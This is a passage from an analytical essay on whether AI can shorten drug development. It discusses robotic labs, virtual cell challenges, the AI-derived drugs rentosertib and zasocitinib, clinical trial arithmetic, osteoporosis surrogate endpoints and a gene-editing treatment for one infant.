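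Many of the largest speed-ups measure how many experiments a laboratory finishes, which can rise without any single experiment getting faster. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe a robotic chemistry system that did 688 experiments in eight days, handling 16 samples at a time. They put the speed-up at around 40 times, because a person would need about half a day for each experiment. At 16 per batch, the robot ran 43 batches. If it worked around the clock and ran them one after another, each batch took about four and a half hours, so someone who wanted the result of only one experiment would have gained little.

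Running experiments side by side does save time when a researcher would otherwise have done them in sequence. At 20 hours each, GPT-5's 29,527 mixtures would have taken 67 years one at a time. It works less well when each experiment depends on the last. The shortest possible time for a project is roughly

number of rounds × time per round,

and extra robots change neither number once they can handle a whole round at once. A project with six rounds of mouse experiments, each lasting half a year, takes three years whether the laboratory has a hundred mice or ten thousand.

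More capable AI might reduce the number of rounds. If it could learn from two rounds what would otherwise take six, the mouse project would take one year instead of three. This may be the best way for AI to get around slow biology. The formula leaves it out because it treats biological waiting time as fixed, even if better planning could make some experiments unnecessary. A laboratory with many robots could also test several possible next steps at once and keep the results it needed, though this costs more and works only when there are few enough possibilities.

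Robots matter more when laboratories have more ideas than they can test. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that as AI makes hypotheses almost free to generate, the backlog will move to laboratory testing. Money can expand laboratory capacity, but building takes time. The US Department of Energy is funding a laboratory with 97 robots, which Ginkgo is due to have running by 2030. Robots cannot increase the supply of volunteers for the human trials that come later.

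### Replacing experiments with simulation

Hebenstreit and colleagues do not consider whether computer simulations could replace slow experiments, because they think this is too hard to predict. Simulation would be the most direct way to shorten the otherwise incompressible time that living things take, since a simulated cell would not need a day to divide and a simulated mouse could grow old in an afternoon.

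The closest thing to a public test is a yearly contest for models of the cell, run by the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. The models must predict the result of a common experiment in which researchers turn down a single gene and measure how the activity of the cell's other genes changes. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes the first contest, which used about 300,000 human stem cells and 300 genes. Entrants saw the results for some of those genes and had to predict the results for the rest in the same kind of cell.

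The models did not consistently beat very simple methods. Almost every model had a higher average error across all genes than a baseline that predicted roughly the average cell every time. Random noise in the measurements explains part of this, and the models did improve at identifying which genes would respond. Valence Labs' *Virtual Cell @ ICLR* cites a separate study in *Nature Methods* in which none of several deep-learning models outperformed deliberately simple baselines. But *How did we get a regression model to the top*, by Turbine, a company that took part in the contest, reports that with relevant training data, models can predict some effects almost as closely as repeated laboratory experiments agree with each other.

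The 2026 contest was harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that entrants had to predict the effects in six types of cell, having seen only how those cells behave undisturbed. This is closer to what biologists need, because they cannot grow many diseased or rare cells outside the body to experiment on. Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, won. Illumina (2026) credits its Billion Cell Atlas, which, judging by its name, is thousands of times larger than the 2025 contest's dataset. The headline of DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the top seven teams all used real experiments to find their answers.

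So far, simulating cells well seems to require a great many experiments, and the kind of data matters too. Hospitals and laboratories hold huge numbers of past records, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that these show correlations rather than causes. To predict what a new drug will do, a model needs data from experiments in which someone changed something in many types of cell and measured the effects, preferably at several later times. It also needs results for the outcome that matters, because a change in gene activity after a few days may be a poor predictor of whether a tumour will shrink.

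Training data on slow processes take a long time to collect. A model that predicts how a drug affects ageing mice would probably have to learn from mice that researchers had followed into old age. AlphaFold similarly learned from protein structures that researchers had spent decades solving. Every later project can reuse the data, so the long wait might come only once. But a model trained on known drugs may fail on drugs that work in new ways, and those are the drugs for which researchers would most like to avoid the experiment.

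Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend using simulations to narrow down candidates before real experiments. A laboratory with 100 possible drugs might use a simulation to choose the 10 most promising and test only those in mice. That would save money and perhaps avoid a round or two of failures, but testing each of the 10 in mice would still take just as long.

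## Rentosertib and zasocitinib: AI-designed drugs in human trials

Two drugs found or designed with the help of AI have got further than the rest. Rentosertib, for a fatal lung disease, entered Phase 3 in September 2026. Zasocitinib, for psoriasis, has finished Phase 3, and the FDA is expected to decide on it in March 2027. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval.

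### How Insilico found rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is a disease of unknown cause that scars the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. The two approved drugs, pirfenidone and nintedanib, slow the damage but don't reverse it.

In 2019 Insilico Medicine searched for a new protein to target. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes the search. The company's software combined data on gene activity in patients' tissue, maps of how proteins affect one another, and the text of papers, trial records and grant applications. The researchers had tested the method by training models on data from before a certain date and checking whether they predicted the targets that drug companies took up later. They limited the search to kinases,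 which are enzymes that control other proteins, and filtered for ones that were new to the field and that a small molecule could block. The kinase TNIK ranked first.

A second program then generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK, using crystal structures that other researchers had published. Chemists made and tested the most promising ones. The first molecules attached tightly to the enzyme, but they dissolved poorly and liver enzymes broke them down too fast, so the team revised them. Insilico named its candidate in February 2021, about 18 months after choosing the target. The first tests in people began that year, and 78 healthy volunteers received the drug or a placebo in one of the two Phase 1 trials.

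### The Phase 2a trial

Phase 2a is a small, early version of Phase 2. Insilico ran it at 22 sites in China with 71 patients, who took either a placebo or one of three doses of rentosertib for 12 weeks. Each group had 17 or 18 people, and about half of the patients were also taking one of the approved drugs. The trial mainly tested safety, but it also measured forced vital capacity, the most air a person can breathe out after a full breath.

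Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* summarises the results of the rentosertib trial, which *Nature Medicine* published in June 2025. Patients on the highest dose, 60 mg once a day, gained an average of 98.4 mL of forced vital capacity (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9). Those on placebo lost an average of 20.3 mL (95% confidence interval from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6).

The difference between the groups is therefore about 119 mL. Combining the two margins of error gives a rough interval of −11 to 248 mL for that difference, which only just includes zero, so chance could explain it. Picking the best of three doses also makes a drug look better than it is. The measurements are noisy too. In two patients, one of them on placebo, lung capacity differed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment. But other evidence favours the drug. Lung capacity improved more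 at higher doses, and a blood protein involved in scarring fell most in patients on the highest dose.

Side effects were a bigger problem than the averages suggest. Citing the journal paper, Buntz (2025) reports in *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* that seven patients stopped treatment because of liver injury or poor liver function, four of them while also taking nintedanib. Only 12 of the 18 patients (67 percent) on the highest dose completed the treatment, compared with 88 percent on placebo. The researchers write that the trial was limited by its small groups, its short follow-up and the fact that every participant lived in China.

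### Where rentosertib's eleven years go

The past dates below come mainly from Insilico Medicine's *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*, and the planned ones from Proffitt's *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026).

| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Insilico chooses TNIK | 2019 | – |
| Insilico names the candidate | February 2021 | 18 |
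| Phase 2a begins, after Phase 1 | April 2023 | 26 |
| Last Phase 2a visit | August 2024 | 16 |
| First patient in Phase 3 | September 2026 | 25 |
| First Phase 3 results (planned) | December 2029 | 39 |
| Approval (hoped for) | September 2030 | 9 |

If all goes to plan, the whole path will take about eleven years, including a year and a half for the part that AI shortened. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after the candidate stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

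The 25-month gap between the two trials was longer than the entire search for the drug. Insilico first planned a global Phase 2b trial of about 270 patients, according to the trade publication GEN. It then decided to go straight to Phase 3 in China instead, while preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong, as Scrip's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported. The Chinese patients had finished treatment by then, so planning, talks with regulators and fundraising probably took up most of the gap.

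Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in the Phase 3 trial of rentosertib on 9 September. The trial will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres over 52 weeks. According to Respiratory Therapy, the main measure is the yearly decline in lung capacity.

The year of treatment is fixed, but recruitment takes longer. Insilico expects to enrol its last patient in November 2028, 26 months after the first. That is about 12 patients a month, or one per centre every four months. Twice as many centres recruiting at the same rate would save 13 months, almost as long as Insilico took to find the drug. Approval would probably come first in China, where all the centres are. The company plans a separate trial in the United States.

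### Zasocitinib

Plaque psoriasis is an immune disease that causes inflamed, scaly patches of skin. Zasocitinib is a pill that blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on some of the immune signals involved. Nimbus Therapeutics, an American company, identified the molecule in 2020 after assessing more than 13,000 compounds with machine learning and physics-based simulations of how molecules attach to proteins. The Japanese drug company Takeda later bought the drug for $4 billion.

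Zasocitinib's Phase 3 programme included nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI reports that in the two main trials, 69 to 71 percent of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo. Differences that large in trials of that size are unlikely to be due to chance.

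Takeda also tested zasocitinib against Sotyktu (deucravacitinib), an existing Bristol Myers Squibb pill that blocks the same enzyme. Gardner (2026), in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, reported in June that zasocitinib had outperformed Sotyktu. In October, Stein Gold (2026), in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, reported that 36.5 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, compared with 13.9 percent on Sotyktu. Stein Gold led the trial, so she is not a neutral judge of the drug, but the comparison was randomised.

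In September 2026, the FDA accepted Takeda's application for priority review, its faster track. pharmaphorum expects a decision in mid-March 2027 (*FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

If the FDA approves zasocitinib then, the drug will have taken about seven years to go from molecule to approval. Rentosertib will take more than nine years from when it was named as a candidate, even on Insilico's own schedule. AI is unlikely to explain the difference. Doctors can see within 16 weeks whether skin has cleared, whereas rentosertib's trial has to follow each patient's lungs for a year. Takeda also had far more money than Insilico, and another company had already shown that blocking TYK2 helps people with psoriasis.

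### What counts as AI-discovered

If the FDA approves zasocitinib, many headlines will probably call it the first AI drug. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, has said that this is "not the term I would use" for a compound from 2020. Critics of the label point out that Nimbus relied largely on physics-based simulation, an older kind of computational chemistry, and used it on a known target. But machine learning helped to choose the molecule, and there is no agreed standard for how much AI use qualifies a drug for the label.

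The "AI-designed" label matters because people will treat an approval as evidence of what AI can do. Zasocitinib's success would show that software can help design a better molecule for a target that other researchers had already validated in patients. It would be very little evidence that AI can work out what causes a disease. That problem is harder, and many trials fail because researchers got the cause wrong.

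Rentosertib is a better test of that because software chose the target too, but even a clear success would leave some doubt. Ren and colleagues found that the drug also blocks several other kinases linked to scarring, though less strongly than TNIK, so it could help patients partly for reasons the software did not predict. Earlier research had also linked TNIK to processes that drive scarring, although nobody had studied it as a target for this disease.

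Both drugs were designed with software from 2019 and 2020. Drugs designed with today's much stronger models will not have Phase 3 results for years, so clinical evidence about AI always concerns older models.

### Failures, and success by phase

Several other AI-derived drugs have failed. BenevolentAI's skin drug BEN-2293 did not work, and Exscientia abandoned its cancer drug EXS-21546. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of these setbacks, attributes Exscientia's decision to a competitor's data, which suggested that drugs of this kind had limited effect. A trial of Recursion's REC-994, for a disease of blood vessels in the brain, found it safe but produced little evidence that it helped. Verge Genomics had used AI to identify a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, which never got past an early trial, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

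Because most drugs fail, a list of failures cannot show whether AI-derived drugs do better or worse than others. The best available count comes from a 2024 analysis that *Redefining drug discovery* summarises. By the end of 2023, 21 of the 24 AI-derived molecules that had completed Phase 1 had succeeded (88 percent), compared with a historical rate of 40 to 65 percent. In Phase 2, which fewer had completed, about 40 percent succeeded, close to the 35.9 percent that Sertkaya and Berger give for drugs in general. Too few AI-derived drugs have finished Phase 3 to calculate a success rate.

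With only 24 drugs, the true Phase 1 success rate could plausibly be from about 69 to 96 percent. Even the bottom of that range is above the historical figures, so the advantage is probably real. But it is little evidence that the drugs work, because Phase 1 mostly tests safety and dose. The 78 people in rentosertib's trial were healthy and had no scarring for the drug to reduce. AI is good at designing molecules that the body absorbs well and that avoid binding to proteins other than their target, which helps in Phase 1 but cannot make up for a wrong target in Phase 2.

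The choice of targets may also make the Phase 1 results look better than they are. Rachel DeVay Jacobson, a biotechnology executive quoted in Scientific Computing World's *Why the AI drug revolution hasn’t delivered*, notes that most of these molecules act on established targets, whose risks researchers already know something about. She sees gains in speed and safety but none so far in efficacy, and says there are too few cases for proper statistics.

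A higher Phase 1 success rate would still be useful. If it rose from 60.2 to 88 percent and the later odds stayed the same, the share of drugs entering trials that win approval would rise from 12.5 to about 18 percent. But the later odds might fall, because drugs that would otherwise have failed in Phase 1 could fail a few years later instead, at greater cost.

### How much time faster discovery saves

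Suppose that a new drug takes 12 years from the start of the search to approval, with 5 years before the first human trial and 7 years after it. This is within the usual range of 10 to 15 years that *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives, though its median of 8.3 years for the clinical part is longer. Suppose also that AI removes 90 percent of the first part and changes nothing else. The total is then

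(5 × 0.1) + 7 = 7.5 years.

Discovery has become ten times faster, but the whole path only 1.6 times. Even instant discovery would leave 7 years.

A 90 percent cut is also optimistic, because those 5 years include animal tests that take a fixed time. Insilico took 18 months to reach a candidate, 63 to 75 percent less than the four to six years that Santoro reports as traditional. With a 70 percent cut, the example comes to 8.5 years. Peter Coveney, a computational scientist at University College London, is more pessimistic, and told Scientific Computing World that in some cases AI might reduce ten years to nine.

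Even so, saving a few years matters a great deal when patients typically survive for two to four. Every drug that follows the faster path would also reach patients earlier by the same amount.

### More approvals without shorter trials

AI could do more good by choosing drugs that work. Suppose 100 drugs enter Phase 1 each year, Sertkaya and Berger's odds apply, and each drug has one average-sized trial per phase. The table shows what happens each year if only the Phase 2 success rate changes.

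| Phase 2 success rate | Drugs entering Phase 3 | Approvals | Trial participants per approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35.9% (today) | 21.6 | 12.5 | 2,600 |
| 50% | 30.1 | 17.4 | 2,200 |
| 71.8% (twice today's) | 43.2 | 25.0 | 1,900 |

At 50 percent there are 39 percent more approvals, although no trial is any shorter.

Doubling either the number of candidates or the success rate would give 25 approvals a year. With twice as many candidates, each approval would still need 2,600 participants. Doubling the success rate would require about 30 percent fewer participants in total, because fewer people would take part in trials of drugs that don't work.

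But both routes need more Phase 3 trials. If hospitals and budgets could support only today's 21.6 a year, a Phase 2 success rate of 50 percent would add 8.5 drugs to a backlog every year. Approvals would stay at 12.5 a year unless companies could tell which of the waiting drugs were most likely to succeed.

### Would more candidates create a backlog?

Tomašev and colleagues think trials could become harder to fill. They call the supply of volunteers "inherently limited" and point out that recruitment problems already delay trials or end them early. AI could make this worse by producing treatments for narrower groups of patients, since each trial would then have fewer people to recruit from.

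A trial can be short of volunteers even when many people have the disease. Insilico estimates that three to five million people worldwide have pulmonary fibrosis, and its trial needs 320. But those 320 have to meet the entry criteria, live near one of the centres and accept the chance of a year on placebo. More centres would reach more eligible patients, as would better matching of patients to trials, which AI can help with. Both cost money, and new centres need trained staff.

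Trials of similar drugs also compete for the same patients. Bristol Myers Squibb enrolled about 1,255 people in *ALOFT-IPF*, its Phase 3 trial of another fibrosis drug, admilparant (Johnson, 2026). The change in lung capacity was significantly better with the lower dose than with placebo, but the higher dose missed statistical significance, even with roughly 400 patients in each group. This suggests Insilico's 320 patients may be too few to detect a modest benefit. If regulators approve admilparant, later drugs may have to show an improvement in patients who already take it, which usually requires a larger trial.

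A lack of funding may limit trials of AI-designed drugs before a lack of volunteers does. Rogelberg (2025), in *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive*, reports that venture investors put about $1.8 billion into AI drug companies in 2021, but about half as much in 2025 by September. In May 2025, Recursion shelved three drugs to cut costs after merging with Exscientia. Insilico Medicine (2026) had named 31 drug candidates by July 2026, and regulators had cleared 13 of them for human trials. Some of the other 18 may be recent or still in animal tests, so the gap is only weak evidence of a backlog.

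Companies can choose which drug candidates to test. With twice as many candidates, a company could test only the best half and get more approvals from the same number of trials. This would require identifying the best half before trials begin, and Phase 2 results so far give little sign that AI can do that.

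## Osteoporosis drugs: why a reliable prediction does not shorten a trial

Amodei thinks trials would be much shorter if AI could predict which drugs would work, because much of their length comes from having to evaluate drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to find out whether it is worth taking. Drugs with large effects can get approved faster. His example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months, and he thinks a very good drug could take about a year from start to finish.

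In a reply published in February 2026, Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster trials, argues that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its duration. A better drug is more likely to pass, but researchers still have to recruit patients, ship the drug to hospitals and wait for the outcome. Trials have become longer even as the science behind them improved. OpenAI gives an average of 83.1 months for 2008 to 2013 and 89.8 months for 2014 to 2018.

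Teslo attributes the one-year figure to Amodei's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In the transcript, Patel supposes that trials take a year, while Amodei says they will go much faster than now but "not infinitely fast". But Amodei's essay contains the figure, so the criticism still applies to his view.

### A good animal model and very large trials

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, a disease in which bones lose density and break easily. It mostly affects women after menopause, when their bodies make less oestrogen. Removing a rat's ovaries causes similar bone loss, and drugs that protect the rat's bones usually protect women's bones too. Teslo credits this rat model for the high success rate of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials, which is 83.7 percent, compared with about 57.8 percent for all diseases.

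That gap may be smaller than it looks. Pharmaceutical Technology cites figures from the data company GlobalData that put the success rate at 83 percent for postmenopausal osteoporosis but only 67 percent for osteoporosis in general. The rat model may also not be the only reason for the high success rate, because companies tend to drop weak candidates before paying for an expensive Phase 3 trial.

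Osteoporosis has predictions about as reliable as any in medicine, but its trials are among the largest. They typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. *Proxy Praxis*, a case study that Teslo worked on for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes the development of Merck's drug odanacatib. Merck spent 12 years and about $1.6 billion in today's money on the programme, which enrolled more than 16,000 women. The drug met its efficacy goals, but Merck abandoned it after an analysis found a higher risk of stroke. The rat model could accurately predict the drug's effect on bone without revealing this risk.

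Few companies now develop osteoporosis drugs. According to Entera Bio, a small company with its own osteoporosis drug, the FDA has approved no new drug for the disease since 2019. Teslo counts only two candidates in late development and blames the cost of trials. Low expected sales probably also matter. The Institute for Progress reports that fewer than 15 percent of patients who have had a fracture receive any osteoporosis drug, and that few took up romosozumab, the drug approved in 2019, because of its price, the need for injections and warnings about heart risks.

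### How many fractures a trial needs

Osteoporosis trials are large because fractures are rare, even among people at high risk. In a trial with two equal groups, one on the drug and one on placebo, each fracture is equally likely to happen in either group if the drug does nothing. The chance that six fractures would all fall in the same group is then 2 in 64, or about 3 percent, which is below the usual cut-off of 5 percent. Five fractures would not be enough, so even a trial of a perfect drug needs at least six fractures in the placebo group before the result is convincing. If 1 in 100 patients on placebo has a fracture each year, a one-year trial needs about 600 patients on placebo and 1,200 in total.

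For less than perfect drugs, a standard approximation is

fractures needed = 42 / (ln *r*)²,

where *r* is the fracture rate on the drug divided by the rate on placebo, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 42 comes from two conventional requirements: a 5 percent risk of a false positive and a 90 percent chance of detecting a real effect. With the same placebo rate of 1 in 100 a year, the formula gives these trial sizes:

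| Share of fractures the drug prevents | Fractures needed | Patients, if followed for 3 years | Patients, if followed for 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 330 | 13,000 | 39,000 |
| 50% | 87 | 3,900 | 11,700 |
| 70% | 29 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| 90% | 8 | 480 | 1,400 |

The trial size in the top row is close to that of real osteoporosis trials. Even if researchers were certain beforehand that a drug prevents 30 percent of fractures, a trial would still need 330 fractures to prove it, which supports Teslo's argument. But a trial of a drug that prevents 90 percent would need only 8. Amodei's argument is about drugs with larger effects, so osteoporosis, where researchers can predict success but the effects are often moderate, doesn't refute it.

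The frequency of the outcome matters just as much. The COVID-19 vaccine trials had enough cases within months because they ran during a pandemic, when many volunteers caught the infection. An equally effective vaccine against a rare disease would have needed a far larger or longer trial.

There are several reasons to watch patients for more than a year, even if a company with an excellent drug could finish in that time by enrolling more of them, as the table suggests. Bone rebuilds itself slowly, so a drug may do little in its first months. Patients take these drugs for years, and their doctors need to know whether the benefit lasts. A small trial is also likely to miss rare harms. If a drug caused one extra stroke a year for every 500 women taking it, there would be about 39 extra strokes in the three-year trial with 13,000 patients. There would be one or two in the trial with 480 patients,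 too few to distinguish from chance.

Existing treatments make the problem worse. Mary Bouxsein, a bone researcher at Harvard, pointed out in 2008 that partly effective drugs had raised the standard for new ones. Suppose an old drug halves the fracture rate and a new drug halves it again. A trial comparing the two needs the same 87 fractures as a trial of the old drug against placebo, but the fractures happen half as often, so it would take 7,800 patients over three years instead of 3,900.

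### Twelve years to accept a familiar measurement

A surrogate endpoint avoids this arithmetic. Researchers can measure bone density in every woman at the start and end of a trial, so they learn something from all of them, not just the few who break a bone. Doctors have routinely measured bone density since the 1980s. In 2013 Bouxsein and other academics started a project called SABRE to show the FDA that bone density could stand in for fractures.

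The team didn't need new experiments, because nearly every osteoporosis trial had already measured bone density. But the data belonged to many companies and research groups, and some datasets had changed owners through mergers. The team had to track down each dataset and negotiate the legal terms. The Institute for Progress reports that this was the slowest part of the work, which the scientists did alongside their normal jobs. They raised only about $2 million in more than a decade, some of it from the National Dairy Council. Dennis Black, one of the leaders, said that more staff to handle the data would have sped up the work.

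The final analysis covered 52 randomised trials and more than 160,000 patients, according to the University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development*. The researchers checked whether the drugs that raised bone density most also prevented the most fractures. They measured this with *R*², which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that changes in density account for all the differences between trials in fracture prevention. A common benchmark for a strong surrogate is 0.65, and at least one measure of density passed it for spine fractures and for fractures elsewhere. Diastolic blood pressure, a well-established surrogate for stroke, has an *R*² of only 0.58. The link was less certain for hip fractures, which are rarer. For these, the team estimated that hip density has to rise by 3.18 percent to predict a significant benefit.

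SABRE applied to the FDA in 2018. The agency accepted its full plan in 2022, promised a decision by January 2025 and approved the surrogate on 19 December 2025. The FDA accepts the change in total hip density after 24 months as evidence in Phase 3 trials of postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture (FDA, 2025).

Gathering and analysing the data therefore took about five years, and getting through the FDA's process took seven. AI could have helped clean the data and draft the applications, but it could not have made companies share their records or the FDA decide on time.

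### What the surrogate changed

The Institute for Progress estimates that trials based on bone density need 500 to 1,000 patients, last less than 18 months and could cost under $100 million. The first test of this is Entera's EB613, a tablet form of teriparatide, a bone-building drug that patients now inject. In July 2025, before SABRE had finished, the FDA agreed that Entera could rely on bone density in a single 24-month trial, according to Entera Bio (2025). In June 2026, the FDA accepted a shorter trial, with about 750 women and the main measurement at 12 months (Entera Bio, 2026). Entera will still follow the women for up to 24 months, partly to check that the effect lasts.

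This trial can be small partly because researchers already know a lot about the drug. The FDA approved injected teriparatide in 2002, and Entera will use the evidence for it to support its own application. Reliable knowledge helped to shorten this trial, but it came from people who had taken the drug. That fits Teslo's further argument that AI will need much more data from early human trials before its predictions are good enough to make later trials a formality. Quicker permission for early trials would help to supply that data.

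Entera plans to start in late 2026 and expects results in the second half of 2028. A trial with a 12-month measurement would therefore take about two years, presumably because the women will not all join at once and the company has to analyse the data afterwards. In August 2026, *Entera Bio data selected for ASBMR plenary session* (Pinching, 2026) still described the trial as planned. Two years is much shorter than three to five, but it is about twice Amodei's figure and does not include the FDA's review.

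### Shorter trials and research investment

Faster trials may also lead companies to develop more drugs. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, looked for this effect in cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. Cancer drugs usually have to extend patients' lives to win approval, so trials take longer for cancers that patients survive longer. A company paid for a trial for advanced prostate cancer that took 3 years. The US government's National Cancer Institute paid for one for early prostate cancer that took 18 years. Across all cancers, Budish and colleagues found fewer trials where testing takes longer. They counted nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread through the body, about 6,000 for cancers that had not spread, and about 500 for preventing cancer.

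Early cancers might instead have fewer trials because there are fewer promising ideas for drugs to treat them. To test this, Budish and colleagues looked at blood cancers, for which the FDA has long accepted surrogates such as blood cell counts. Among blood cancers, longer survival was not associated with fewer trials. When patients died quickly, so that a surrogate would save little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials. Both findings make it more likely that the long wait itself discourages research.

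Blood cancers have 112 percent more trials, including publicly funded ones, than other cancers with similar survival. Teslo misreports this figure as private research spending. The difference in trials falls to 78 percent after adjusting for the number of patients, or 59 percent after adjusting for the years of life lost. Budish and colleagues estimate that each year cut from the time to market increases research by 7 to 23 percent.

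Each year of testing takes a year from a drug's patent-protected sales, because a patent lasts 20 years from filing and companies usually file before trials begin. This gives companies a reason to avoid long trials. If the cancer estimate carried over to osteoporosis, cutting two years from trials would increase research by roughly 15 to 50 percent. That is highly uncertain, but investors did respond to Entera's shorter trial. The company raised $275 million a month after the FDA accepted it, according to Globes' *Entera Bio raises $275m for Phase III osteoporosis drug trial* (2026).

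### When a surrogate misleads

Regulators had good reason to be careful, because bone density had failed to predict fractures before. Doctors once hoped that fluoride would treat osteoporosis, since it makes bones denser. A large trial then found that it increased bone density but did not reduce fractures. Later studies found that this was because fluoride changes the mineral in bone into a form that is denser but more brittle. From the mid-1990s, companies had to show that new osteoporosis drugs prevented fractures.

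The Institute for Progress considers fluoride an exception, because almost all other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that build or break down bone. It also argues that a drug like fluoride would now fail in animal tests. RAPS, an association for people who work in drug regulation, reports that the FDA recommends testing bone quality in rats without ovaries and in a larger species before human trials. These are good safeguards, but SABRE's data come from existing types of drug, so they are weaker evidence about a drug that works in a completely new way, which is the kind people hope AI will invent. An AI system that searched for molecules to raise bone density might find some that do so without making bones stronger.

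Another objection to bone density is weaker, because it concerns which patients will have a fracture. The European drug regulator, EMA (2006), warned that density alone is a limited guide to this, since the size, shape and inner structure of bones matter too. A surrogate only has to predict how much a drug will change the fracture rate, and SABRE tested whether density does.

A surrogate for benefit does not protect patients from unrelated harms. Odanacatib would have looked good on bone density, and a trial of 750 women would probably have missed the strokes. When a reader of the essay on Asimov Press raised the general worry about bad surrogates, Teslo accepted that some approved drugs might work less well, as long as patients got more good drugs overall. That may be a reasonable trade, especially if regulators keep tracking patients after approval.

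### When a very good drug could finish early

Another reader replied that if every patient in a trial became perfectly healthy within a few months, nobody would insist on 15 more years of study. Teslo concedes part of this in a footnote. Researchers can check the results partway through a trial and stop it if the benefit is so large that continuing would be unnecessary or unethical.

This works best when patients are already ill and would not recover without treatment. If a drug cleared up a disease that never goes away untreated, a few dozen patients might be enough to show that it worked. The approach works less well for prevention. Most women in an osteoporosis trial would have no fracture in the first few months even on placebo, so an absence of fractures among women taking the drug would be weak evidence that it worked.

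The same reader expected very capable AI to find faster ways of testing drugs, such as accurate simulations or organs grown from a patient's cells. Teslo agrees that AI could help to find new surrogates by comparing data from many trials, but expects institutions to delay them. SABRE supports this, since it took 12 years even with a familiar measurement and decades of existing data. The Institute for Progress suggests that new markers could take several decades under the current system, because researchers would first have to produce the data. Governments could shorten much of that by paying for the work and requiring companies to share trial results, but they could not shorten the time it takes to find out whether patients whose marker improved also did better.

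### Drugs against ageing

Ageing is the hardest case. Teslo writes that proving an effect on lifespan would mean following many people for decades, and that this has discouraged investors. The time needed would depend on what the drug does.

About 2 in 100 people aged around 70 die each year, and the risk of death doubles about every eight years. A drug that immediately made them biologically eight years younger would halve their risk. By the formula above, a trial with fewer than 6,000 people could detect this within a year, so Amodei would be right about such a drug.

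A drug that only slows ageing is much harder to test, even if it works very well. Suppose it slows ageing by a quarter. After four years, a 70-year-old who takes it has aged by three years instead of four, and their risk of death is only about 8 percent lower than it would have been. After 16 years it is 29 percent lower. Because the effect takes time to build up, a shorter trial needs far more people. Proving the benefit would take roughly 110,000 people over five years, or 12,000 over ten.

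Amodei proposes finding reliable biomarkers of ageing, measurements that would show within months whether a drug was working. He adds that they must be "non-Goodhart-able", meaning that they still track health when people design drugs to improve the measurements. Bone density did not meet this requirement with fluoride, which raised density without reducing fractures.

AI might well propose good candidates for such a marker. But SABRE could validate bone density only because researchers had already run dozens of long trials that measured both density and fractures. Nobody has a similar set of trials for ageing, because nobody has yet shown that a drug makes people live longer by slowing ageing. At least one such drug, and probably several, would have to go through a long trial before regulators could trust the marker. Trials of later drugs could use the marker and avoid most of the wait.

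Private companies are unlikely to pay for those first trials. In the cancer data, about 120 trials with a known funder lasted more than 20 years, and almost all of them had public funding.

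## The gene-editing treatment made for one infant: how much of the delay is regulation

Proving that a drug slows ageing could take decades, but in February 2025 a baby in Philadelphia received a drug that did not exist when he was born. KJ Muldoon was born with a life-threatening enzyme deficiency, and his doctors had the drug designed to correct his particular mutation. The FDA took about a week to permit its use. His case helps show which parts of regulation take time and what patients would lose without them.

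### Six months from diagnosis to first dose

KJ was born in August 2024, and doctors diagnosed severe CPS1 deficiency within days. Breaking down protein produces ammonia, which the liver needs the enzyme CPS1 to turn into harmless urea. Without the enzyme, ammonia builds up and damages the brain. About half of babies with the severe form die in early infancy. The others need a strict low-protein diet and drugs that remove nitrogen, usually until they can have a liver transplant.

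Two doctors, Kiran Musunuru and Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas, led the team that made the treatment. They used a base editor, a relative of CRISPR that changes a single letter of DNA without cutting through both strands. Tiny droplets of fat carry two kinds of RNA into the liver cells. One contains instructions for making the editor, and the other is a guide RNA that leads the editor to the mutation. A child with a different mutation might need only a new guide.

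Over the autumn and winter, the researchers tested editors and guides in cells with KJ's mutation. They then tested the drug in mice and monkeys, and searched for places in human DNA that the editor might change by mistake. CHOP, the children's hospital that treated KJ, says it gave the first dose in February 2025. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, says design, testing and treatment took six months (Doudna (2026), in *Kiran Musunuru and Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas*), so the FDA's week was about 4 percent of the total.

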